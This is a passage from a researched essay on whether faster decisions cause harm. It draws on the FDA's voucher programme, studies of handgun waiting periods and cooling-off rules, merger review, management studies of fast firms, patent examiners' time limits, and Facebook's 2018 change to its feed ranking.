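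Most of the objections concerned who received vouchers and who influenced the decisions. BioSpace's *FDA Opens Pilot Run of Commissioner Voucher Program* reported in July 2025 that the agency would choose at most five companies in the first year, based on statements of no more than 350 words. The selection criteria included lower prices and manufacturing in the United States, neither of which shows that patients need a drug urgently. Within a year the agency had issued 22 vouchers. Three went to developers of psychedelic drugs after President Trump was in contact with the podcaster Joe Rogan, according to Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil*.

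In January 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says* (Sutter, 2026) reported that Richard Pazdur, a former senior FDA official, said the barrier between political appointees and review decisions had been breached. The review of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield supports his concern. Sanofi reportedly asked to give up the drug's voucher after the acting head of the FDA's drug centre interfered in the review, and her successor confirmed the interference in a memo. BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* describes this case and the agency's surprise rejection of another voucher drug, bitopertin, which shows that a voucher did not guarantee approval. The same article quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who wanted to end the programme because the FDA already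 had other fast procedures.

According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. The approved drugs included a weight-loss pill and the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. On 12 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources and internal documents, that the FDA had shelved the programme. The agency had reportedly issued no vouchers since Makary left in May, new requests were not progressing, and the council of political appointees that oversaw the reviews had stopped operating.

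The health department replied that the pilot was continuing and that the FDA was using comments from a public hearing in June to refine it. In BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, an FDA spokesperson said that career staff were still meeting their commitments to faster review. The reported closure and the official replies could both be largely true if the agency was honouring old vouchers without issuing new ones. They conflict over the nine products still under the scheme, which Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* warned might return to the standard review time of ten to twelve months. The programme may yet revive. Tobacco Reporter's *Sara Brenner Named Acting FDA Commissioner* (2026) announced on 1 December that Brenner, who had defended the vouchers at their launch,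 was the agency's new acting head.

The approvals show that the FDA can reach some decisions much faster, but it is too early to know whether those decisions were good, since harmful reactions often take years to appear. It is also unclear how much the vouchers contributed. The FDA approved one of the 12, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, without the council's involvement and on a timetable typical of its existing fast procedures for cancer. Patients who needed other drugs may also have waited longer, because reviewers who were busy with a voucher drug could not work on other applications. The agency had already lost some 3,500 employees in early 2025, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*.

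### How long a review should last

Another month of review is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more harm than patients suffer by waiting. Suppose a drug would save 50 lives a month, and reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that another month would reveal a defect that would otherwise kill 2,000 people before the drug was withdrawn. The extra month would prevent 20 deaths on average, but 50 patients would die waiting, so the reviewers should approve the drug now. If doctors took longer to recognise the defect, so that it killed 8,000 people, the extra month would prevent 80 deaths on average, and the reviewers should continue.

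The right length of review therefore varies with the disease. Delay did far more harm with AIDS in 1988 or COVID-19 in 2020 than it does when several similar drugs already work well.

The value of slower review also depends on how reversible the harm is. If a pill causes a rash that clears up within a week, doctors can learn about it from patients with little harm done, but practolol's damage to the eyes was permanent. That damage appeared only after long use, so reviewers would not have found it by spending a few more months reading the application. They would have needed longer trials, or reports from a country already using the drug.

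A drug can also go to a few patients before it goes to everyone. Guanoxan, a drug for high blood pressure that often affected the liver, was sold in Britain but not in the United States. The manufacturer wrote to every British doctor about the danger. Wardell and Lasagna estimated from 1971 sales that patients used it less than 0.25 per cent as much as methyldopa, a standard treatment. This suggests, but does not prove, that doctors kept it for patients other drugs hadn't helped. Those patients could benefit from it while very few others faced the risk.

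## Evidence from waiting periods and cooling-off rules

A waiting period fixed by law delays everyone by the same amount, including people who have already thought carefully, whereas drug reviewers can spend longer on an application that worries them. Such laws are still useful evidence because legislatures have introduced and repealed them on known dates, so researchers can compare what people did with and without the delay.

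The laws come in two designs. A *waiting period* delays the act itself, as when someone pays for a gun and collects it a week later. A *cooling-off rule* lets the act go ahead but allows a few days to cancel it. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) recounts how Congress considered both in 1968 for loans secured on the borrower's home. The House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before the deal. After negotiations with the Senate, the law instead let borrowers sign at once and cancel within three days. The negotiators gave no reason for the change, which meant that a borrower with doubts had to notify the lender rather than simply not sign.

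Waiting periods and cooling-off rules can change what people do in three ways. Anger, despair or enthusiasm may fade. New information may arrive, such as a competitor's price or the result of a police check. The added trouble may also put people off, however good their reasons were. A count of how many people went ahead can't distinguish these effects, since all three reduce the number.

### Handgun waiting periods

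American states have required handgun buyers to wait, typically for two to seven days. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) matched every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014 with yearly death records. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a waiting period at some point in those years.

Luca and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. If gun homicides fell from 6 to 5 per 100,000 adults in states that adopted a waiting period, and from 6 to 5.8 in other states over the same years, the estimated effect of the waiting period would be a fall of 0.8 per 100,000. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without it. They also adjusted for background-check laws and, in some versions of the analysis, for poverty, income, alcohol consumption, age and other differences between states.

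One estimate is that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent, or 36 a year in an average state, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 28 per cent. Homicides by other means did not rise detectably, so there was no sign that killers were switching weapons.

States choose when to pass gun laws, perhaps in response to crime, which could distort the comparison. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994. It required background checks on people buying handguns from dealers, and a five-day wait to give local police time to run them. The Act created new waiting periods in only 19 states, because the others already had a wait or could check buyers instantly.

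Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook had used the same law in a study published in 2000, but they counted some states as gaining a waiting period they already had. Tennessee, for instance, had long made buyers wait fifteen days. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently and again found a 17 per cent fall in gun homicides. That result depends on separating the effect of the wait from that of the background check. In their simplest comparison, which ignores the checks, the estimated fall is about 10 per cent and could easily be due to chance.

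| Years and adjustments | Gun homicides | Gun suicides | Other suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2014, adjusted for background checks | −17% | −11% | −6% |
| 1977–2014, also adjusted for economic and population differences | −17% | −7% | −1% |
| 1990–1998, the Brady years, same adjustments | −17% | −6% | +2% |
| 1977–2014, same adjustments plus a separate trend for each state | −12% | −1% | +5% |

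The last row allows each state's death rate to have its own steady upward or downward trend, which helps avoid crediting a waiting period with a decline that had already begun. The effect on homicides becomes smaller but remains, while the effect on gun suicides nearly disappears. This adjustment may be too strict, since a separate trend for each state can also absorb a real effect that builds up slowly. The homicide results also have weaknesses. Gun homicides were already about 7 per cent lower in the year before a state adopted its waiting period, although that estimate is imprecise. The effect was also smaller when Luca and colleagues gave every state equal weight, which suggests that large states such as Pennsylvania and Florida account for much of it.

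In November 1998, a national instant background check replaced the Brady Act's five-day waiting period. Many states then dropped their own waiting periods because the police no longer needed time to investigate buyers. If Luca and colleagues are right, the wait had been preventing deaths independently of the check, and making the check faster also removed that protection.

### Conflicting studies of homicide and suicide

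The economist Griffin Edwards and his colleagues studied purchase delays between 1990 and 2013 and reached almost the opposite conclusion. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they found no effect on homicides but a substantial fall in gun suicides, with no matching rise in other suicides. Their period includes the Brady years, so the choice of dates cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two groups may have classified state laws differently or adjusted for different factors.

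More recently, Arnold and Priestley (2025) found that waiting periods cut gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by 2 per cent, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. Guns account for slightly over half of American suicides, so a 5 per cent fall in gun suicides should lower the total by about 2.7 per cent if nobody switches to another method. The 2 per cent fall is therefore consistent with little switching. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, presumably because people living closer could drive across the border and buy a gun the same day.

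Even people who switch from a gun to another method are more likely to survive. About 90 per cent of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with a little over half for two other common methods, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. If a waiting period kept guns from 100 people and all of them still attempted suicide by one of those two methods, roughly 35 fewer would die. Because so few people survive an attempt with a gun, a right to return the gun within a week could not replace a one-week waiting period.

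Reviewers have become more confident about waiting periods as studies have accumulated. According to Public Health Law Research, a 2005 review of seven studies found their results inconsistent or too weak to support a conclusion. In 2020, the research organisation RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* reported "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. RAND's published standard for this grade requires at least two supporting studies and none that contradict them. Finding no clear effect, as Edwards and his colleagues did for homicide, presumably does not count as a contradiction.

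The last scheduled edition of RAND's review, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). We Are The Mighty, a military news site, lists waiting periods among the laws that the review links to reductions in suicides and some homicides. RAND is also more confident in this edition that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. Those laws overlap with waiting periods because buyers must wait for their permits. Luca and colleagues counted some permit systems as waiting periods for this reason, but the effect of waiting periods on homicides remained when they adjusted for permits separately.

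More studies of the same laws may not settle how much waiting periods reduce gun deaths. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, point out that researchers have only 50 states to compare and states often pass several gun laws within a short time. With so little data, studies can miss real effects, and statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. The finding that waiting periods reduce gun deaths is therefore more credible than any particular percentage, and it remains uncertain whether they mainly prevent homicides or suicides.

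### The court ruling on New Mexico's wait

In May 2024 New Mexico began requiring most gun buyers to wait seven days. Paul Ortega, a retired police officer, tried to buy a handgun the day the law took effect. He already owned several guns and passed the background check immediately, but the dealer could not give him the handgun for a week, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham* (2025). Ortega and another buyer, Rebecca Scott, challenged the law.

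In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that New Mexico's seven-day waiting period for gun purchases probably violates the constitutional right to bear arms. According to the dissenting opinion, the law would probably save about thirty-seven lives a year, a figure quoted in the Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Gov. Lujan Grisham statement on court ruling against 7-day waiting period* (2025). But the legal test concerned the wording of the Second Amendment and the history of gun regulation, so evidence that the law saves lives could not decide the case. The judges told a lower court to suspend the law and decide how far the suspension should reach. The full court later refused to rehear the case, according to Gun Tests' *Major Western States Win*. The waiting period remained enforceable until the lower court acted, according to the New Mexico Attorney General's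 *Attorney General Guidance* (January 2026).

Ortega's purchase illustrates a weakness of fixed delays. A buyer who already has guns at home can act on an impulse while he waits for another gun. A law that exempted existing owners would probably keep most of its benefit, but the state would need a reliable way to identify them.

### Consumers' rights to cancel

The first American cooling-off rules targeted door-to-door salesmen. Michigan gave buyers a right to cancel in 1965, and the Federal Trade Commission later adopted a national rule giving them three days. Witnesses at the Commission's 1971 hearing described salesmen who posed as survey takers to get inside and stayed until the resident gave in. One salesman told a widow with three children that a set of encyclopedias was a ticket to college. Supporters of the rule expected buyers to recover from the sales pitch, compare prices and change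 their minds.

Very few buyers used the rule to cancel. In a 1981 survey for the Commission, none of about 1,400 consumers reported using it. One reason was that about 82 per cent of those who had bought something covered by the rule received it only after the three days had passed, so they had to decide whether to cancel before they had seen the product.

Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses in 2010, mostly home-improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel, 35 per cent said buyers never used it, and another 29 per cent said fewer than 1 per cent did. The businesses that agreed to answer may not be typical, and their estimates came from memory. But a different survey in 1981 also found a low rate, with buyers cancelling 0.3 per cent of door-to-door companies' contracts.

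Telling customers aloud about their right to cancel appears to make cancellations more likely. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53 per cent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller said he avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". However, sellers chose whether to mention the right, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as keeping better track of cancellations.

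The right to cancel could have value even if few buyers use it. Sovern said in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can back out. Some officials reported a sharp drop in complaints after their states passed cooling-off laws. But sellers have little reason to fear a right that almost nobody uses. In Michigan, which already had the rule, 68 people complained to one consumer office about door-to-door sales in a year, and only seven of them had asked the seller to cancel within the three days. Before the national rule existed, many reputable companies already allowed returns for longer than three days.

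In an online survey, Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University in Australia asked 759 people to choose between products, with either a right to cancel their choice or a need to confirm it. Those with a right to cancel kept their first choice even when the alternative was better. According to Harrison, about 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked if they still wanted to opt in. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, which describes the test, suggests that people keep their first choice because they value a thing more once they own it, tend to leave arrangements as they are, and like to behave consistently with what they have already done.

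Cancellation rights at least cost little. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. Sovern mainly worries that legislators who believe they have dealt with a problem will stop looking for a remedy that works.

### Abortion and divorce

Some other waiting rules burden people more. Several American states require a woman to receive counselling and then wait a day or more before an abortion. If the counselling has to be in person, she must travel to the clinic twice, which may mean losing wages and paying for childcare on both days. The pregnancy also advances while she waits, which can make the procedure more expensive or rule out pills. A woman who made up her mind before she called the clinic bears these burdens and gains nothing from more time to think. If fewer women have abortions under such a rule,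 some may have reconsidered, but others may have been unable to make the second trip.

Since 2021, Chinese couples who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying, during which either spouse can withdraw the application. Both must then return in person within another 30 days or the application lapses. This protects couples who applied after a quarrel, but it also lets one spouse block a divorce the other has wanted for years, at least until the other goes to court. A fall in registered divorces would therefore include couples who reconciled, couples who gave up and couples who went to court, and only reconciliation is clearly what a cooling-off rule is meant to produce.

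### The waiting period before a merger

The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger above a certain size to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before completing it. The companies must describe the deal and their businesses, and hand over certain internal documents in which their executives discuss competitors and markets.

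One of the two agencies then examines the merger. Its staff can read the documents and telephone customers and rivals to ask whether prices are likely to rise. Most mergers raise no concern and go ahead. If the staff are worried, they can demand much more material before the 30 days run out. The companies then have to wait, usually until 30 days after they have supplied it, and that can take months. To stop the merger, the agency has to ask a court. If it does nothing, the companies may merge once the time is up, as a drug company could start selling under the 1938 law if the FDA missed its deadline.

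The wait comes before the merger because companies are hard to separate afterwards. Within a few months they may have combined their computer systems, closed overlapping factories, dismissed staff and learned each other's prices. A court can still order them to split, but it cannot easily recreate the two original competitors.

The 30-day delay is useful because it gives information, time and legal power to officials who do not share the companies' interest in the deal. It is not expected to calm the executives down. Unlike the gun laws, it also treats easy and difficult cases differently. A harmless merger is delayed by about a month, usually after much longer negotiations, while a doubtful one waits for as long as the investigation needs.

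### When a fixed delay helps

How well a waiting period prevents impulsive harm depends on how long the impulse lasts. Suppose that some people buy a gun in a rage, and that each day half of those who still want to use it lose the wish. After a two-day wait, a quarter of the buyers would still want to use the gun, and after a seven-day wait, fewer than 1 per cent would. If half lost the wish each month instead, 85 per cent would still have it after seven days.

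A company's reasons for a merger or a new product usually last for years, much longer than a wait of a few weeks. Robodebt took 41 days to go from the minister to approval, and the government wanted the savings as much at the end as at the beginning. Some pressures on organisations pass quickly, such as Merrell's eagerness to have thalidomide on sale by Christmas. A manager rushing to launch before a rival's announcement has less reason to rush after the announcement.

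The gun studies are therefore weak evidence that a compulsory pause would improve decisions made by companies or governments. The benefit of giving outsiders time to act might still carry over. But outsiders could not use a mandatory one-month wait before a large launch if the company could keep its plans secret. Merger reviewers can use their 30 days because the company must tell them what it intends, they have staff to study it, and they can extend the wait if they find a problem.

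The consumer studies may apply more directly to organisations. Reversing a decision takes effort, both for a buyer who has signed a contract and for a ministry that has started a programme. An official who proposes stopping a programme may also have to admit a mistake or oppose a superior, so formal permission to cancel is unlikely to be enough. The Australian survey suggests the alternative of letting an approval lapse unless somebody asks for it again, but the choices of 759 people in an online test are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave.

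The harm caused by waiting matters as much for organisations as for individuals. A week's wait for a handgun is a minor inconvenience for most buyers, although it could be dangerous for someone facing an immediate threat. A routine merger can also wait a month, but patients who need a lifesaving medicine may not be able to. The harm from delaying AI systems, like the harm from halting trading, would also have to be weighed for each use.

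People can also avoid a delay, as some gun buyers near a state border apparently do. Companies can structure a deal to fall outside a notification rule, unless the law treats that as evasion, or sell a new product first in a country that does not require a wait. Arnold and Priestley's results suggest that a rule covering a whole region would prevent more deaths than the same rule in scattered states. Delays for companies that operate in many countries may also be more effective when they cover a whole region.

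## Whether faster organisational decisions are worse decisions

Psychologists have long studied a trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which people who take less time over a judgment make more mistakes. Many executives assume that companies face the same trade-off. Management researchers who have compared fast and slow companies disagree about whether they do, partly because the researchers have measured different things.

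### Eight computer makers

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing so quickly that executives often had wrong or outdated information. Eisenhardt's team interviewed all 53 top executives and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each firm, such as whether to launch a product. They measured decision time from the first deliberate action, such as calling a meeting, to the executives' commitment to act. This covers only the first part of the lead time, because the firm still had to carry out the decision.

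| | Four fast firms | Four slow firms |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.5 to 4 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Options considered | 2 to 4, all at once | 2, usually one after the other |
| Regular operations meetings per week | 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Sales trend, 1983–84 | Rising at all four | Flat at three, falling at one |
| The following year | Sales up by at least half at all four | One bankrupt, two with lower sales, one recovering under a new chief executive |

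The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, and a different kind. They looked at orders, stock and cash every day or week, while one slow team spent about six months forecasting technical trends. Eisenhardt thought executives who follow current figures already understand the business when a problem arises, and have practice responding together.

Considering several options at once also saved time. A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed cash, so it negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares to the public. When its preferred partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. The decision took three months. Another firm, Presidential, spent nine months on a single product option. When that collapsed, it needed five more months to find an alternative.

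Executives in the fast teams disagreed about as much as those in the slow teams, but if they could not agree after everyone had given an opinion, the chief executive decided, often with the manager most affected. Presidential, one of the slow firms, waited for a consensus and decided only after several opponents had left. Eisenhardt also thought that experienced advisers and detailed plans gave executives the confidence to commit to a decision.

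A slow process could still end in a hasty choice. The chief executive of a firm called Alpha worked alone on one product for most of a year, and then his colleagues rejected it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he consulted none of them and chose a different product that nobody had seriously analysed.

Eisenhardt called her evidence about performance "tenuous". If speed had nothing to do with sales, the chance that the four fast firms would be exactly the four with rising sales would be one in seventy, so coincidence is unlikely. But success may have caused the speed. A growing firm has more money and more acceptable options, and its executives may have less to quarrel about. The best evidence that speed improved performance is the slow firm that recovered. Its new chief executive made decisions faster, and sales rose by half in his first year, but he also made other changes.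 Even if speed did help these firms, it might help less in other industries, because in theirs a company that fell behind found it hard to catch up.

### Conflicting results from other firms

Judge and Miller tested some of Eisenhardt's findings in 1991. As she had found, firms that decided quickly tended to consider many options at once, whatever their industry. But faster decisions were associated with better performance only in fast-changing industries.

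Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, followed one internet start-up for 19 months. The start-up made decisions faster and faster until it went bankrupt. Perlow and colleagues argued that a firm's own emphasis on speed can create the need for speed that executives usually attribute to their market. For example, a company that rushes out a flawed product may then have to rush out a replacement, with even less time to get it right.

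Speed may not have been the start-up's only problem. The firm was probably Versity.com, an online education company that posted lecture notes from colleges across the country. Perlow observed Versity.com for 19 months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2003). She realised only towards the end that its leaders had avoided speaking honestly even about the company's core purpose, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work*. By contrast, Eisenhardt's fast teams had argued openly before deciding. This one case cannot show whether the start-up went bankrupt because it decided too fast or because nobody would voice disagreement.

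*Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020), the largest of these studies with detailed figures available, found no overall link between speed and quality. It used complete answers from 117 British firms with 50 to 489 employees, out of 236 approached. Each firm chose one recent major decision, most often an investment in marketing, such as support for a new product. One senior manager rated how quickly the team had made the decision. Another rated its quality, based on how well it met its original aim, its effect on the firm's performance and its overall merit. Using two people prevented one manager's optimism from raising both ratings.

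Differences between the firms, their teams and their markets accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in decision quality. Adding speed raised this to only 26 per cent. The figure rose to 38 per cent when Shepherd and colleagues allowed the effect of speed to depend on how fast the firm's market was changing and how much room it gave firms to grow and survive mistakes (its *munificence*).

| The firm's market | Decisions made faster were rated | Chance of so strong a link if speed made no difference |
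|---|---|---|
| Changing fast, munificent | Better | Under 0.1% |
| Changing fast, hostile | Worse | 2.8% |
| Stable, munificent | Perhaps slightly worse | 7.8% |
| Stable, hostile | About the same | 39% |

These results could reconcile the earlier studies. Demand for microcomputers was growing by more than 10 per cent a year when Eisenhardt studied their makers, so many of those firms could probably have survived a mistake. Shepherd and colleagues argue that firms in munificent markets have the money to reverse a bad decision, whereas a firm in a hostile market may not survive one. One of the three questions they used to measure munificence was whether a false step could ruin the company. But probably few of the 117 firms were in markets that were both very hostile and changing very fast, so the finding about such markets relies heavily on the statistical model.

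Teams that decided faster did not seem to analyse less. The amount of information a team gathered and analysed had a correlation of 0.35 with the quality of its decision, but only 0.01 with the speed of its decision. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) *Fast and high-quality decision-making* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2023) argued that executives who share information constantly can decide faster and better, because they spend less time on office politics and on explaining things to one another.

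The *Deciding Fast* survey could not include firms that had already failed. Suppose 100 firms decide fast and 30 go bankrupt as a result, while the other 70 rate their decisions 6 out of 7. Another 100 decide slowly, all survive, and they rate their decisions 5. Fast decisions would look better in a survey of the survivors. Shepherd and colleagues report that a 2005 study by Forbes looked at survival itself and found that new firms were less likely to last if they decided fast. Eisenhardt's study suffers less from this problem because she followed all eight firms for a year, including the one that went bankrupt.

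The ratings have weaknesses too, because both managers had taken part in the decision they were judging and already knew its results. If it had gone well, one might remember the process as quick while the other rated its quality highly. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as in Eisenhardt's study, since an earlier experiment with hypothetical choices linked plentiful resources to faster decisions by executives. Shepherd and colleagues found no sign of this problem in a statistical test, but they acknowledge that following firms over time would give stronger evidence of cause.

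### Patent examiners with less time

Evidence on whether speed causes worse decisions is better when someone other than the decision-maker sets the time. The US patent office gives its examiners a fixed number of hours per application, and fewer as they are promoted. An examiner of artificial-intelligence inventions gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 of the government pay scale and 23.4 hours at grade 14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

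A patent examiner must search earlier patents and publications (*prior art*) to check that an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding and explaining a reason to refuse it is expected to grant the patent. The 1938 drug law had a similar default. Under such a rule, a lack of time should mainly increase wrongful approvals, not wrongful refusals.

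In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications that the patent office had finished with by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, so the results do not simply reflect lenient examiners rising to senior grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received easier cases.

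Examiners granted more patents after each promotion. Their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10.3 points higher when Frakes and Wasserman separated the effect of promotion from that of years of experience. Halving the time examiners had for each application therefore led to roughly 10 to 19 more grants per 100 applications, in an office that granted 68 per cent overall.

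The quality of examination also fell. Examiners with less time did less of their own searching and rejected fewer applications as obvious. Frakes and Wasserman measured searching by the share of a patent's listed prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. Obviousness rejections are especially slow to prepare because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an easy next step.

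More grants would not be a problem if the additional patents were valid. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After an American examiner's time was cut, the patents that examiner granted were less likely to have succeeded in the other two offices. This suggests that at least some of the extra grants were mistakes.

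Promotion also brings higher pay and, at the top grades, more authority to sign decisions without review, but neither seems to explain the increase in grants. Examiners get pay rises within a grade without losing any time, yet their grant rates eventually fell as they stayed in it. Grants also increased after the lower promotions, which do not change who reviews the work. The adjustment for experience is less certain, because it relies on examiners who stayed in a grade for some time before promotion.

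Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). This estimate is less certain than the effect of promotions, because nobody has tried giving every examiner twice as much time.

The patent study and the company studies measure speed differently. Eisenhardt counted calendar months, and Shepherd and colleagues asked managers whether they had decided quickly, partly in comparison with rivals. Frakes and Wasserman counted hours of work. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, but the applicant may wait several years for a decision. Cutting the 19 hours to 10 would therefore barely shorten the wait, but would probably result in more bad patents.

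A company can reach a decision in two months instead of twelve by holding more meetings each week and considering its options at the same time. If it instead saves time by giving its lawyers and safety engineers one day to find an objection, the decision is likely to be worse, particularly if their silence counts as approval. AI's effect on the quality of institutional decisions will likewise depend partly on whether it adds to the review of a proposal or replaces that review.

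### Good for the firm and harmful to others

An invalid patent is usually welcome to the company that receives it. It harms customers who pay a monopoly price and rival inventors who have to pay for a licence or abandon their work. An executive answering the questions in *Deciding Fast* would probably give the decision to apply for the patent a high score.

The main limitation of the management research as evidence about social harm is that it measures sales, profit, survival and executives' own satisfaction, which may not reveal injuries to people outside the firm. If researchers had surveyed managers at the asbestos company Turner Brothers in 1965, its most profitable year, they might well have classed the managers' decisions as good.

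A firm has some reason to avoid harming outsiders, since injured customers may return goods or sue. That reason is weaker when the victims are not customers, cannot identify the cause, or fall ill decades later, as with asbestos.

The practices that helped Eisenhardt's fast firms may do little for people outside those firms. Zap's executives checked orders every day and would have noticed quickly if a decision was losing sales, but those figures would not have shown them that a supplier's factory was poisoning a river. A firm's executives can also review complaints, injuries and pollution each week, but the firm has less reason to track these than its orders.

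The advantage of a market with plentiful resources also goes mainly to the firm. A rich company can abandon a failed product and try another, so a quick decision carries little risk for its owners, but this does not help someone the product has blinded. If executives decide fast because the company can survive a mistake, they may take too little care to avoid harm that other people cannot recover from.

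None of this shows that fast decisions harm outsiders more than slow ones do. To find out, researchers would have to time decisions as Eisenhardt did, then look for harm in sources the firm does not control, such as hospital records, court judgments and recall notices. They would also need to include decisions to stop or repair something, because a company that recalls a dangerous kettle after a week rather than a year may lose money but protects its customers.

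## Platform ranking changes and the pace of research on their harms

Social media companies control most of the data that would show whether their fast decisions harm people outside the company. Facebook, Instagram and X each use a ranking algorithm, software that scores the posts a user could see and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the feed. A company can change the scoring for every user without making or shipping a physical product. Outside researchers who test how ranking affects people's politics have often needed more than two years to publish.

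### How a ranking change is made

Engineers use an A/B test to evaluate a ranking change, such as giving comments more weight than likes. They show the new ranking to a random share of users, leave everyone else with the old one, and compare the groups. If comments, visits and other measures of engagement are higher under the new ranking, managers can release it to all users.

Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* described an early version of the routine in 2013. Facebook's engineers met weekly to discuss improvements to its main feed. They spent three months building one change, which brought back older posts users had missed, and tried it on 80 per cent of the company's employees. Likes, comments and shares on friends' posts rose by 5 per cent, and Facebook released the change.

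The test can be short because the groups can be very large. If 20 per cent of users comment on a given day and each group has a million people, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 0.06 percentage points between them. A change that raised commenting to 20.2 per cent would be clear after one day. The software records every comment anyway, so measuring the effect takes almost no extra work.

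According to *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, platforms test ranking changes regularly and intensively, but mostly in private, and they only sometimes publish selected results. Outsiders therefore may not know that a ranking has changed, let alone what the company learned from the test.

A test on a small share of users can also mislead the company, because publishers write for the whole audience and have little reason to change their posts until everyone has the new ranking. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* makes a similar point about academic trials, which usually change one person's use of a platform but not that of the people around her. Critics of social media mostly worry about what happens when everyone's use changes.

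### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company feared they might eventually leave. In November the feed's managers chose a new goal, "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note about setting the weights for each kind of interaction in just over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, studied earlier experiments, and settled on 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", and 30 for a substantial comment. They then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes earned 100 points, while a post with 20 angry faces and 10 substantial comments earned 400.

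Facebook ran three tests of the formula at various strengths before releasing it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour friends and family over publishers (Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, 2018). He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value it more. Hagey and Horwitz used internal documents to show that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, 2021).

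| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | An employee asks whether extra weight for emoji reactions will favour controversial posts |
| 11 January 2018 | Facebook announces the change |
| Summer 2018 | Many users tell Facebook's surveyors that their feeds have got worse |
| Autumn 2018 | The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complains that divisive posts spread best, and a Facebook researcher finds that posts with negative comments get more clicks |
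| April 2019 | Facebook researchers report that European political parties have turned to harsher posts, and a data scientist proposes limiting posts that travel through chains of reshares |
| January 2020 | Facebook decides to give all emoji reactions less weight |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook reduces the boost for posts likely to travel through such chains, but only on civic and health topics and in a few countries |
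| September 2020 | Facebook approves a weight of zero for the angry face |
| August 2021 | Facebook says it is expanding tests that give less weight to how likely people are to comment on or share political posts |
| September and October 2021 | The Wall Street Journal and other news organisations publish the internal documents |

The concern the employee raised in late 2017 was correct. According to a report carried by Canal Meio, the employee compared a post about buying a coffee, which might get a few likes, with one about a political figure punching another, which would get angry faces and therefore more distribution. Colleagues agreed that this was possible. In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to four times that of a like, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, but it took 32 months from the launch to approve removing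 the weight altogether.

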